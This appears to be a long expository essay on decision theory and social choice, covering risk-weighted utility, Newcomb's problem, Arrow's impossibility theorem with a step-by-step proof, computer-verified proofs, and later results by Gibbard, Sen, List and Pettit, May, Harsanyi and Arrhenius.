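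The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that Allais's choices can be rational. Expected-utility theory lets people decide how much they value each outcome, but not how much weight to give the worst and best cases. Buchak adds a function r to represent that weighting. The value of a gamble is then the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each possible improvement, the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. This equals ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. Someone with r(p) = p² is cautious, because a one-half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter.

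Suppose that nothing has utility 0, 100 million francs has utility 1 and 500 million has utility 2. With r(p) = p², the four options are worth:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This person chooses A and D without assigning any special utility to regret. If she maximized expected utility, she would choose B, which would be worth 1.09.

In 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs replied that people who violate the sure-thing principle can end up following a plan that is worse than another available plan whatever happens. Suppose the person above has chosen A and then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. She has 100 million for certain, worth 1, but the gamble L is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She will pay a small fee to swap it for L, which leaves her with B's prize minus the fee, although she could have chosen B for free.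 If she foresees this, she may pay not to be told about her ticket, so that she keeps A.

Buchak accepts that it is sometimes rational to turn down free information. A defender could also say that the person should stick to the plan she first thought best and refuse the swap. The strength of that reply depends on whether a rational choice may take account of earlier plans. Gustafsson and Thornley disagreed over a similar question, whether a rational choice may take account of options already refused.

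### Newcomb's problem

Some of the deepest disagreements in decision theory are among people who all accept utilities, credences and averaging. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

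Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state *given* your choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Jeffrey's theory ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be, so in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in place, so let p be your credence that the closed box contains the million:

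- One box: p × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. It is also better in Savage's framework if the states are "full" and "empty", because it pays more in each state.

Such reasoning can go wrong. A lazy student might argue that, whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied. Both theories reject this argument, but for different reasons. The causal theorist says that studying helps to cause a pass, whereas taking one box does not put money in it. The evidential theorist says that studying makes a pass more likely, just as taking one box makes the million more likely.

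People who take one box usually end up richer than people who take both, and they ask why the others aren't rich if they are so rational. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a friend who could see inside the closed box would always tell you to take both. They also offer a counterexample in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that a person has the gene, but giving it up would not protect anyone from cancer. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more about the gene by deciding to smoke.

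More axioms have not settled the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because each side can derive its rule from conditions on preference. Bolker's theorem supports the evidential theory, and in 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem for the causal one. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer. In 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% one. These figures are not directly comparable, but among those who picked a side, the share for two boxes was about 60% in 2009 and 56% in 2020.

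## What does Arrow's theorem prove, and how?

Most decision theorists agree that a rational person's preferences should not go round in a circle. A group's preferences can do so even when none of its members' do. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Uma want to go on holiday together and rank three cities as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Sam | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |
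| Uma | Cairo | Athens | Berlin |

Rosa and Uma prefer Athens to Berlin, Rosa and Sam prefer Berlin to Cairo, and Sam and Uma prefer Cairo to Athens. So each city loses to another by two votes to one. The group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the academic who preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

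When there is a cycle, the order of voting determines the result. If the friends choose between Athens and Berlin first and then compare the winner with Cairo, they go to Cairo. If they start with Berlin and Cairo, they go to Athens, and if they start with Athens and Cairo, they go to Berlin.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Condorcet and later writers on voting studied the properties of particular methods. In 1950 Arrow instead listed some properties that a voting method should have and asked which methods have them all. He proved that no method does if there are at least three options.

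### Arrow's conditions

A preference profile is a list of rankings of the options, one for each person. The table above is an example. Arrow was looking for a rule that turns each profile into a single social ranking, and he called such a rule a social welfare function. The rankings may contain ties, but they don't record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives no way to put two people's utilities on the same scale.

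In their modern form, the conditions are:

- *Any profile.* The rule must work whatever rankings people have. There are 13 ways to rank three cities if ties are allowed, so three friends have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles, and the rule needs an answer for each.
- *Social ranking.* The answer must be a ranking, possibly with ties. It can't be a cycle, so if it puts Athens above Berlin and Berlin above Cairo, it must put Athens above Cairo.
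- *Unanimity.* If all three friends prefer Athens to Berlin, the social ranking must put Athens above Berlin.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The social ranking of Athens and Cairo must depend only on how each friend ranks those two cities, and not on where anyone puts Berlin.
- *No dictator.* There must be nobody whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows. A rule that simply copies Rosa's ranking fails this condition.

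Independence is the hardest to grasp, and it is easiest to see in a rule that breaks it. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving points for each position, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. In the table above, each city gets 3 points, so all three tie. Now suppose the friends' rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Berlin | Athens | Cairo |
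| Sam | Cairo | Athens | Berlin |
| Uma | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |

Rosa still prefers Athens to Cairo, and the other two still prefer Cairo. But Cairo has now moved ahead of Athens, by 3 points to 2.

Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after people have voted. He thought the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how voters had ranked the dead candidate. The example doesn't quite fit, because the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas the condition compares profiles in which they differ. The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. He saw no reason why the new social ranking should have any particular relation to the old one if people's tastes change.

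Arrow described his conditions as value judgments. The theorem doesn't show that a fair rule must meet them, and they are not always reasonable. For example, if selfish people are dividing a pie, a rule need not handle a preference for a smaller slice.

### The proof

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and finitely many voters, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. One way to prove this is to look for a voter whose change of mind changes the result. The economist Salvador Barberà introduced this idea in 1980, and *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos 2005) uses it in the argument below. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions, and let B be any option.

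**Step 1. If every voter ranks B either first or last, then B is also first or last in the social ranking.** This holds even if half the voters rank B first and half rank it last.

Suppose it did not. Then some option A would be at least as high as B in the social ranking, and some option C would be no higher than B. (If A and C are the same option, it ties with B, and we can replace one of them with a third option.) Now let every voter who doesn't already prefer C to A move C above A, leaving B where it is. The rule must still give an answer, because it works for *any profile*. Nobody has changed their ranking of A and B, or of B and C, so by *independence* A is still at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Since the result is a *social ranking*, A is at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by *unanimity* C must be above A, which is a contradiction.

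**Step 2. Some voter can move B from the bottom of the social ranking to the top.** Suppose every voter puts B last. By *unanimity*, B is last in the social ranking. The voters then move B from last place to first, one at a time, without changing anything else. Once all of them have switched, *unanimity* puts B first in the social ranking. By step 1, B is never in the middle, so it must jump from the bottom to the top when one particular voter switches. We'll call her Petra.

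| | Voters before Petra | Petra | Voters after Petra | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before she switches | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| Just after she switches | B first | B first | B last | B first |

**Step 3. Petra decides the social ranking of any two options other than B.** Take any profile in which Petra prefers A to C, however the others rank them. We want to show that the social ranking puts A above C.

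We now change the profile by moving only B. The voters before Petra put B first, the voters after her put B last, and Petra puts B between A and C. Everyone now ranks A and B as they did just before Petra switched in step 2. B was last in the social ranking then, so by *independence* A is above B now. Everyone also ranks B and C as they did just after she switched, when B was first in the social ranking, so by *independence* B is above C. Since the result is a *social ranking*, A is above C. Nobody changed their ranking of A and C when we moved B, so by *independence* A was above C in the original profile.

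**Step 4. Petra also decides between B and any other option.** Take another option A and a third option C. Repeating the first three steps with C in place of B gives a voter who decides the social ranking of any two options other than C, including A and B. This voter must be Petra. When she switched in step 2, the social ranking of A and B reversed although no other voter had changed their mind, which could not have happened if somebody else decided between A and B. Petra is therefore a dictator.

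We found Petra by asking the voters to switch in a certain order, but any other order would have led to her too. A rule can't have two dictators, because they might disagree.

*A Straightforward Proof of Arrow's Theorem* (Fey 2014) gives a seven-step proof that builds on one Ning Neil Yu published in 2012. Fey's proof needs no lemma about first and last places. Fey finds a voter whose switch changes the social ranking of A and B, then extends that voter's power to other pairs one at a time.

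### What the theorem rules out

Every rule for ranking three or more options fails at least one condition, and for simple rules it is easy to see which:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ranking, because of Condorcet's cycle |
| Majority vote on each pair, with no answer if there is a cycle | Any profile |
| Borda's points | Independence |
| Number of first choices | Independence |
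| Alphabetical order, whatever people prefer | Unanimity |
| Copying Rosa's ranking | No dictator |

Counting first choices is the most familiar of these rules. Suppose two voters rank three cities in the order Athens, Berlin, Cairo, and three rank them Berlin, Athens, Cairo. Berlin leads by three first choices to two. If two of Berlin's supporters now move Cairo to the top, Athens and Cairo have two first choices each and Berlin has one. Athens now places above Berlin, although every voter ranks those two cities in the same order as before.

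A rule fails a condition if it violates it for even one profile, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular election will go wrong. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking for many profiles. The political scientist William Riker nevertheless took the theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others have answered that nobody should have expected a rule to meet all the conditions, and much of the later work is about what becomes possible without one of them.

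Arrow's word "dictator" can also mislead, because a dictator's preferences need only match the results, not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits closest. He is therefore always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he has no influence of his own. This can happen only because some profiles never arise. If any profile is possible, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else disagrees with him.

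With only two options, majority voting meets every condition, because a cycle needs at least three options and there is no third option whose position could affect how the other two are ranked. The proof uses a third option in its first, third and fourth steps.

Step 2 also needs a finite number of voters. If there were one voter for every whole number, they would never finish switching, and the social ranking might not change at any particular voter. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that the theorem does fail for infinitely many voters. The trick is to call some sets of voters "large", so that:

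- for any set of voters, either it or the set of everyone else is large, but not both;
- the voters who belong to both of two large sets also form a large set;
- any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is.

The group ranking puts A at least as high as B whenever the voters who do so form a large set. If one large set of voters ranks A at least as high as B, and another ranks B at least as high as C, the voters who belong to both sets rank A at least as high as C. These voters also form a large set, so the result is a ranking. No voter is a dictator, because all the others form a large set and can outvote her. This rule is of little use for elections, because mathematicians can prove that such a collection of large sets exists but can't specify one.

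### How Arrow found it

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow describes how he discovered the theorem. He had read Russell on mathematical logic at school, and in 1940, in his last term at the City College of New York, he took a course on the logic of relations with Tarski, whom the war had stranded in the United States. In that course, Arrow studied transitivity as a property that any relation might have or lack. He also proofread Olaf Helmer's English translation of Tarski's logic textbook.

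As a graduate student in economics, Arrow wanted to know how a firm would choose between investments if its owners had different expectations. He supposed that a majority of the shares would decide, and asked whether the majority's preference was transitive. After a few attempts, he found that it wasn't. He assumed this was well known, and regarded it as a nuisance that spoiled his theory.

Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that advised the US Air Force. People there were applying game theory to US-Soviet relations, and Helmer, who now worked at RAND, asked how this could make sense when von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined utility for individuals, not countries. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this by using Abram Bergson's social welfare function, and Helmer asked him to write an explanation.

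Arrow started from people's rankings and tried one voting rule after another. When none worked, he looked for a proof that none could. His first version assumed that no single person could decide the outcome for even one pair of options. He expected that without this assumption he could easily find a rule with a different dictator for each pair. Instead he found that "dictatorship sort of propagates itself," meaning that a person who could decide one pair could decide every pair.

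Suppose one of the three friends, Rosa, always settles how the social ranking orders Athens and Berlin. She ranks the cities Athens, Berlin, Cairo, and the other two rank them Berlin, Cairo, Athens. The social ranking puts Athens above Berlin because Rosa does, and Berlin above Cairo because everyone does. It must therefore put Athens above Cairo, although only Rosa prefers Athens to Cairo. By independence, this result doesn't depend on where anyone ranks Berlin, so the social ranking puts Athens above Cairo whenever Rosa does.

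Arrow called the result an impossibility theorem, but his boss, the economist Tjalling Koopmans, found the name too pessimistic, so Arrow published it as a "possibility theorem."

### Blau's counterexample

In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that the theorem was false as Arrow had first stated it. In place of unanimity, Arrow's original conditions required that an option should not fall in the social ranking when people move it up in their own, and that no part of the social ranking should be fixed whatever people prefer. They also required the rule to work only for a sufficiently wide range of profiles, which Blau took to mean that people could rank some set of three options in every possible way.

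Eichinger (2009) describes the counterexample in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*. It has four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom is called Glutton. People may rank a, b and c however they like, but everyone must put d either first or last, and the others all put it at the opposite end from Glutton. The rule follows Glutton on a, b and c, and the others on d.

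The result is always a ranking, because d is always at one end of it. Glutton isn't a dictator, because he never gets his way on d. The rule meets Arrow's other original conditions too. The proof above fails at the start of step 2, which needs a profile where everyone puts the same option last. No such profile is possible here, because when Glutton puts d last, the others put it first, and when he puts a, b or c last, he puts d first, so the others put d last.

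Arrow told Kelly that the discovery was a great surprise. Blau repaired the theorem by requiring the rule to work for every profile. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) agreed that the criticism was fair but thought the repair relied on much stronger assumptions than Arrow's. He argued that the original difficulty was less serious than it looked. In the 1963 second edition of his book, Arrow also required the rule to work for every profile, and he replaced two of his old conditions with unanimity. Later versions assume less, for example that people can rank any three options in every possible way.

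### Proofs checked by computer

Arrow's original statement of the theorem contained an error that went unnoticed for seven years, which is a good reason to have software check the proof. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) mentions that statement as one of several published claims about voting that turned out to be false. Another came from the logician Richard Routley, who complained in 1979 that the standard proofs of Arrow's theorem were invalid and claimed to have extended the theorem to infinite populations. A counterexample refuted his claimed extension.

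In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle to check two of Geanakoplos's three proofs. Nipkow found no errors in the one given above, but two of its steps needed more detail. One was the claim in step 1 that A and C are different options, which took about 20 lines to prove. The whole Isabelle proof took 350 lines, plus about 100 lines of preliminary results, compared with a page and a half in the original. Geanakoplos's third proof was harder to check because its main lemma required several cases. In formalizing it, Nipkow also dropped the usual but unnecessary assumption that there are finitely many options.

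Tang and Lin (2009) used a computer for part of the proof in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*. They considered rankings without ties and showed that if the theorem failed for some larger number of voters or options, it would also fail for two voters and three options. They removed an option from a rule by having every voter rank it last and then ignoring it, and removed a voter by having two voters always submit the same ranking. They proved that one can always choose the option or the pair of voters so that the smaller rule still has no dictator.

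This left a finite problem. Two voters can each rank three options in six ways, which makes 36 profiles. A rule assigns one of six social rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. That is far too many to check one by one, but the program abandoned each partial rule as soon as it broke unanimity or independence. In less than a second it found exactly two rules that met both conditions, and in each, one voter was a dictator. Tang and Lin also had the program list the rules that meet independence alone. The list was short enough to read through, and it led them to a new theorem that includes Arrow's as a special case.

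In *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Liang formalized Yu's proof in Lean and explained each step in ordinary English. Yu's method finds a pivotal voter for each pair of options, so Liang had to prove that these voters are all the same person. Liang's final statement assumes finitely many options, an assumption Nipkow had shown to be unnecessary.

In *A full formal representation of Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Yamamoto, Wang and Galvão de Almeida (2026) wanted a proof closer to the kind Arrow had liked as a student, which used as few words as possible. They worked in second-order logic, which allows quantification over profiles as well as over people and options. With ties allowed, two people ranking three options can produce 13² = 169 profiles, and the derivation lists them all as premises.

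The derivation then assumes that there is no dictator and considers one profile in which the two people disagree about b and c. If b and c tie in the social ranking, the other conditions lead to a violation of transitivity. If one ranks above the other, the person who agrees with that order is a dictator. Every case therefore contradicts an assumption, and the derivation reaches this conclusion on line 2,313 without using the idea of a pivotal voter. Yamamoto and colleagues wrote out every line only for two people and three options, and explained partly in words how the same steps repeat for larger groups.

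## What did the impossibility results after Arrow settle?

Arrow's theorem became a model for many others. Each proves that nothing can satisfy all of a set of conditions that seem reasonable individually. The proofs don't show which condition to drop, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recommends reading such results as descriptions of trade-offs. Several positive theorems show what a group gains by relaxing a condition.

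### Strategic voting

Arrow's rules rank all the options, but an election usually needs only a winner, and voters may not submit their true rankings. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false one. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no strategy-proof rule meets all of these conditions:

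- It works for any profile.
- It always picks exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

Suppose fifteen councillors are deciding what to build. They use Borda's points, with 3 for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | Park | Library | Pool | Car park |
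| Six others | Library | Pool | Car park | Park |
| The other eight | Pool | Library | Park | Car park |

The pool, which eight of the fifteen councillors put first, wins with 37 points to the library's 36. Greta prefers the library to the pool. If she submits the false ranking library, park, car park, pool, the library wins with 37 points to the pool's 36.

The theorem guarantees such an opportunity in at least one profile but doesn't show that voters will often find one. To find one, Greta needs to know how everyone else will vote. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some rules, working out a successful lie can also be computationally very hard. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees doubt that all strategic voting is objectionable. In the US presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate, voted for Al Gore to stop George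 W. Bush. They preferred Gore to Bush, so their votes expressed a sincere preference.

One way to avoid the theorem is to let chance pick the winner. If we draw one voter at random and elect her favourite, nobody gains by lying. But if she has two equal favourites and we toss a coin between them, we may elect the one that everybody else likes less. Eberl's *Verifying Randomised Social Choice* describes a theorem that rules out a general repair. With at least four voters and four options, no lottery rule can treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, be strategy-proof, and never choose a lottery when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Four voters can rank four options in 31,640,625 ways if ties are allowed, but Brandl and colleagues, including Eberl, needed only 47 of these to show that the four conditions contradict each other. Eberl then used the proof assistant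 Isabelle to turn the computer's output into a proof that people can read, and while doing so found a serious flaw in another published paper.

### Two people and one book

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal because a majority could outvote you on matters that are nobody else's business. He proved that the problem extends well beyond majority rule. If a rule works whatever preferences people have, never produces a cycle and respects unanimous preferences, it cannot give even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

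Sen's example involves two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd decides whether he reads the book, and he wants to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it" in the social ranking. Prude decides whether he reads it, and he doesn't want to, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the social ranking is circular. If each man decides for himself, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, although both would prefer the reverse.

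Gammie (2026), in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, used Isabelle to check the proof, and notes that Sen's analysis of liberalism has attracted much criticism. Some critics would limit the rule to people who don't meddle. Others think Sen misdescribed rights. In their view, Lewd's right to read is a freedom to act and doesn't require anyone to rank whole states of society by Lewd's preferences. These critics can accept the theorem but reject the bridging premise that connects it with liberty.

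### Combining judgments

Groups also have to combine beliefs about connected questions. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a problem that can arise when a court has three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
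| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of judges can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each judge is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They required a rule to work for any consistent views people hold, produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, and treat all members alike. They also required *systematicity*, meaning that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, in the same way for every proposition. No rule meets all these conditions when the questions include two independent claims and their conjunction.

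The table is enough to prove this for three people. Exactly two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach" and two accept "the defendant is not liable". A rule that treats judges alike and propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the court would then find the defendant liable with no contract and no breach.

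Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this theorem the first of a long list. A later theorem implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties, because "Athens is preferable to Berlin" is also a proposition that people can accept or reject.

Many groups give up systematicity. They vote on the premises and let logic determine the conclusion, so this court would find the defendant liable. List and Pettit show that a group using this procedure can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In their example, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so provided that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim has a majority of two to one, and the group gives up the pay rise although all three workers are against it.

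A group can instead accept only what more than two thirds of its members accept. In the court's case this guarantees consistency, because any three such majorities share at least one member, so the group's views could contradict each other only if that member's own views did. But the three judges would then accept nothing, since no statement has more than two votes.

### When majority rule works

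With two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that gives a result for any set of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds positively to support. The last condition means that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour.

The proof starts with the case where equally many people vote for each option. If everyone switches sides, the result must reverse, because the rule treats the options alike. It must also stay the same, because the rule treats voters alike and the totals have not changed, so it must be a tie. If one option is ahead, its extra supporters can be treated as abstaining at first, which makes a tie, and then voting one at a time. The first extra vote breaks the tie in its favor, and the others cannot undo that.

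Any other rule for two options therefore breaks one of May's conditions, sometimes for a good reason. A jury that needs a large majority to convict does not treat the options alike, because it presumes innocence, and a company that counts votes by shares does not treat voters alike.

With more options, majority rule still works if people's preferences are *single-peaked*, as the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Suppose five people favour tax rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%. The middle rate, 25%, beats any higher rate, because three people want 25% or less. It also beats any lower rate, because three want 25% or more. If the group adopts the middle proposal, nobody gains by lying about their favourite. For example,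 the person who wants 45% changes nothing by asking for 60%, and could only lower the result by asking for less than 25%.

Black's condition excludes Condorcet's cycle. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle one last. Rosa, Sam and Uma each put a different city last, so whichever city is in the middle, one of them ranks it last. Some political theorists hope discussion can help people see their disagreement as lying along one line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments comparing people's rankings before and after group discussion fit this idea, but that the idea needs more evidence.

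### Spoilers

Polls suggest that Gore would have beaten Bush in Florida in 2000 if they had been the only candidates, but with Nader on the ballot Gore lost. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) studies a condition that prevents such spoiler effects. The condition requires that a candidate who wins without a newcomer in the race, and who would beat the newcomer head to head, still be among the winners when the newcomer joins.

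They proved that no voting method for up to four candidates can meet this condition, treat voters alike, treat candidates alike, and choose a single winner whenever no two head-to-head contests have the same margin. The single-winner requirement is weak in a large election, where equal margins are unlikely. Several known methods meet all four conditions with three candidates, but with four, people have to choose between methods such as Ranked Pairs, which gives a single winner whenever the margins differ but allows spoilers, and Split Cycle, which prevents spoilers but sometimes leaves several winners.

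The proof relies on a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false constraints has a solution. Holliday and colleagues applied it to methods that use only head-to-head results, and verified in Lean that an encoding of the problem as constraints was correct. They then proved that an impossibility for these methods extends to all methods.

### Riker and Mackie on democracy

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker argued against government by the will of the people on the grounds that different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and that whoever controls the agenda can exploit a cycle. He held that the value of elections lies in letting people remove bad officials.

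Suppose 34% of voters rank three candidates A, B, C, 33% rank them B, C, A, and 33% rank them C, B, A. A has the most first choices, but 66% of voters rank A last. B would beat either rival head to head.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that such problems are much rarer in practice than Riker supposed. He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had presented as cycles, including votes in the US Congress on slavery and on school funding, and argued that almost none of them were cycles. He also argued that reasonable voting rules usually give the same result when voters' preferences are realistic. Even in the example above, Borda's points and head-to-head voting both choose B.

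Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on assumptions about voters. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles for three voters produce a cycle, or about 6%. The share rises to about 9% for very large electorates, and cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows. But real voters don't choose their rankings at random, and even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much less common.

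Arrow's theorem has no bearing on these frequencies, so Mackie's reply is a good answer to the charge that actual elections are usually arbitrary. His reply does not answer someone who thinks a will of the people must exist for every possible set of preferences, but Riker needed a separate argument for that requirement.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even if the rules use each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and not only their rankings, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people. Suppose one policy gives Rosa 9 and Sam 1, and another gives Rosa 3 and Sam 4. The totals are 10 and 7, which favours the first policy. If we divide Rosa's numbers by three, they represent her preferences equally well, but the totals become 4 and 5, which favours the second.

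Arrow's problem changes once we allow comparisons of welfare between people. If we can compare how well off people are, we can rank policies by the position of the worst-off person, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, we can add them up, as utilitarians do. Both rules meet the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed that when both kinds of comparison are possible, a few further conditions leave only two families of rules. One gives priority to the worst off, then the next worst off, and so on. The other ranks policies by total welfare, except perhaps when totals are equal.

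This solution requires someone to justify the comparisons. One way to make them is to set everyone's favourite outcome at 1 and least favourite at 0, but this would count a person content with cheap food as no better off than someone content only with caviar.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a sum of utilities by another route. Suppose each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

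W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

An example shows where the sum comes from. In outcome R, Rosa has utility 1 and Sam has 0. In outcome S, Rosa has 0 and Sam has 1. In outcome E, each has ½. A fair coin toss between R and S also gives each of them an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and E. Society must be indifferent as well, which means that

W(E) = ½W(R) + ½W(S).

Society therefore cannot give E any extra credit for being equal.

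The theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply Rosa's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the weighted sum stays the same, so even the claim that everyone counts equally depends on an interpersonal comparison.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of welfare, since the utilities represent only choices among gambles. Suppose two cautious people each choose the gamble with the highest average square root of their own welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots. Welfare levels of 36 and 64 then score 6 + 8 = 14, while levels of 0 and 100 score 0 + 10 = 10. Total welfare is 100 in both cases, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare would be indifferent.

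In 2017 the philosopher Hilary Greaves replied that this objection assumes welfare already has an exact scale of its own. In Greaves's view, words such as "well-being" were never precise enough to determine such a scale, so Harsanyi went as far toward defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. This reply treats utility as an explication of well-being. It will not satisfy people who think one pain can be twice as bad as another regardless of which gambles anyone would accept.

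### Arrhenius's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people exist, and the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 how hard this is. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, a small population of excellent lives is worse than some enormous population of lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

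The problem remains even if we give up the sum. In population A, 10 people are at welfare level 100. In B, those 10 people are at level 101, and there are 10,000 more people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. B seems better than A, because everyone in A benefits and the added lives are worth living. In C, all 10,010 people are at level 2. C seems better than B, because welfare is equal and the total is 20,020 instead of 11,010. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A, which means that 10,010 people at level 2 are better than 10 people at level 100.

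The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius looked for weaker conditions that still conflict. In a version published in 2011, he proved that no transitive ranking of populations meets all five of these:

- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- *General non-extreme priority.* A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference between excellent lives and barely good ones for some sufficiently large number of others.
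- *Non-elitism.* It is no worse to bring one better-off person down slightly if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- *Weak non-sadism.* There is some number of lives of suffering that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- *Weak quality addition.* Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

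Adding up welfare breaks the last condition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh both the terrible lives and the excellent ones. Some economists instead subtract a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding, which avoids the repugnant conclusion if the level is high enough. But with a critical level of 5, adding 100 people at level 4 lowers the total by 100, while adding one person at level −20 lowers it by only 25. The theory therefore ranks adding the one life of suffering above adding the 100 good lives, which breaks weak non-sadism.

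Philosophers who accept the proof have responded in different ways. Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive. In a 2021 paper, 29 scholars, mostly philosophers and economists, argued that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.

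## Why did these projects succeed where other formal philosophy failed?

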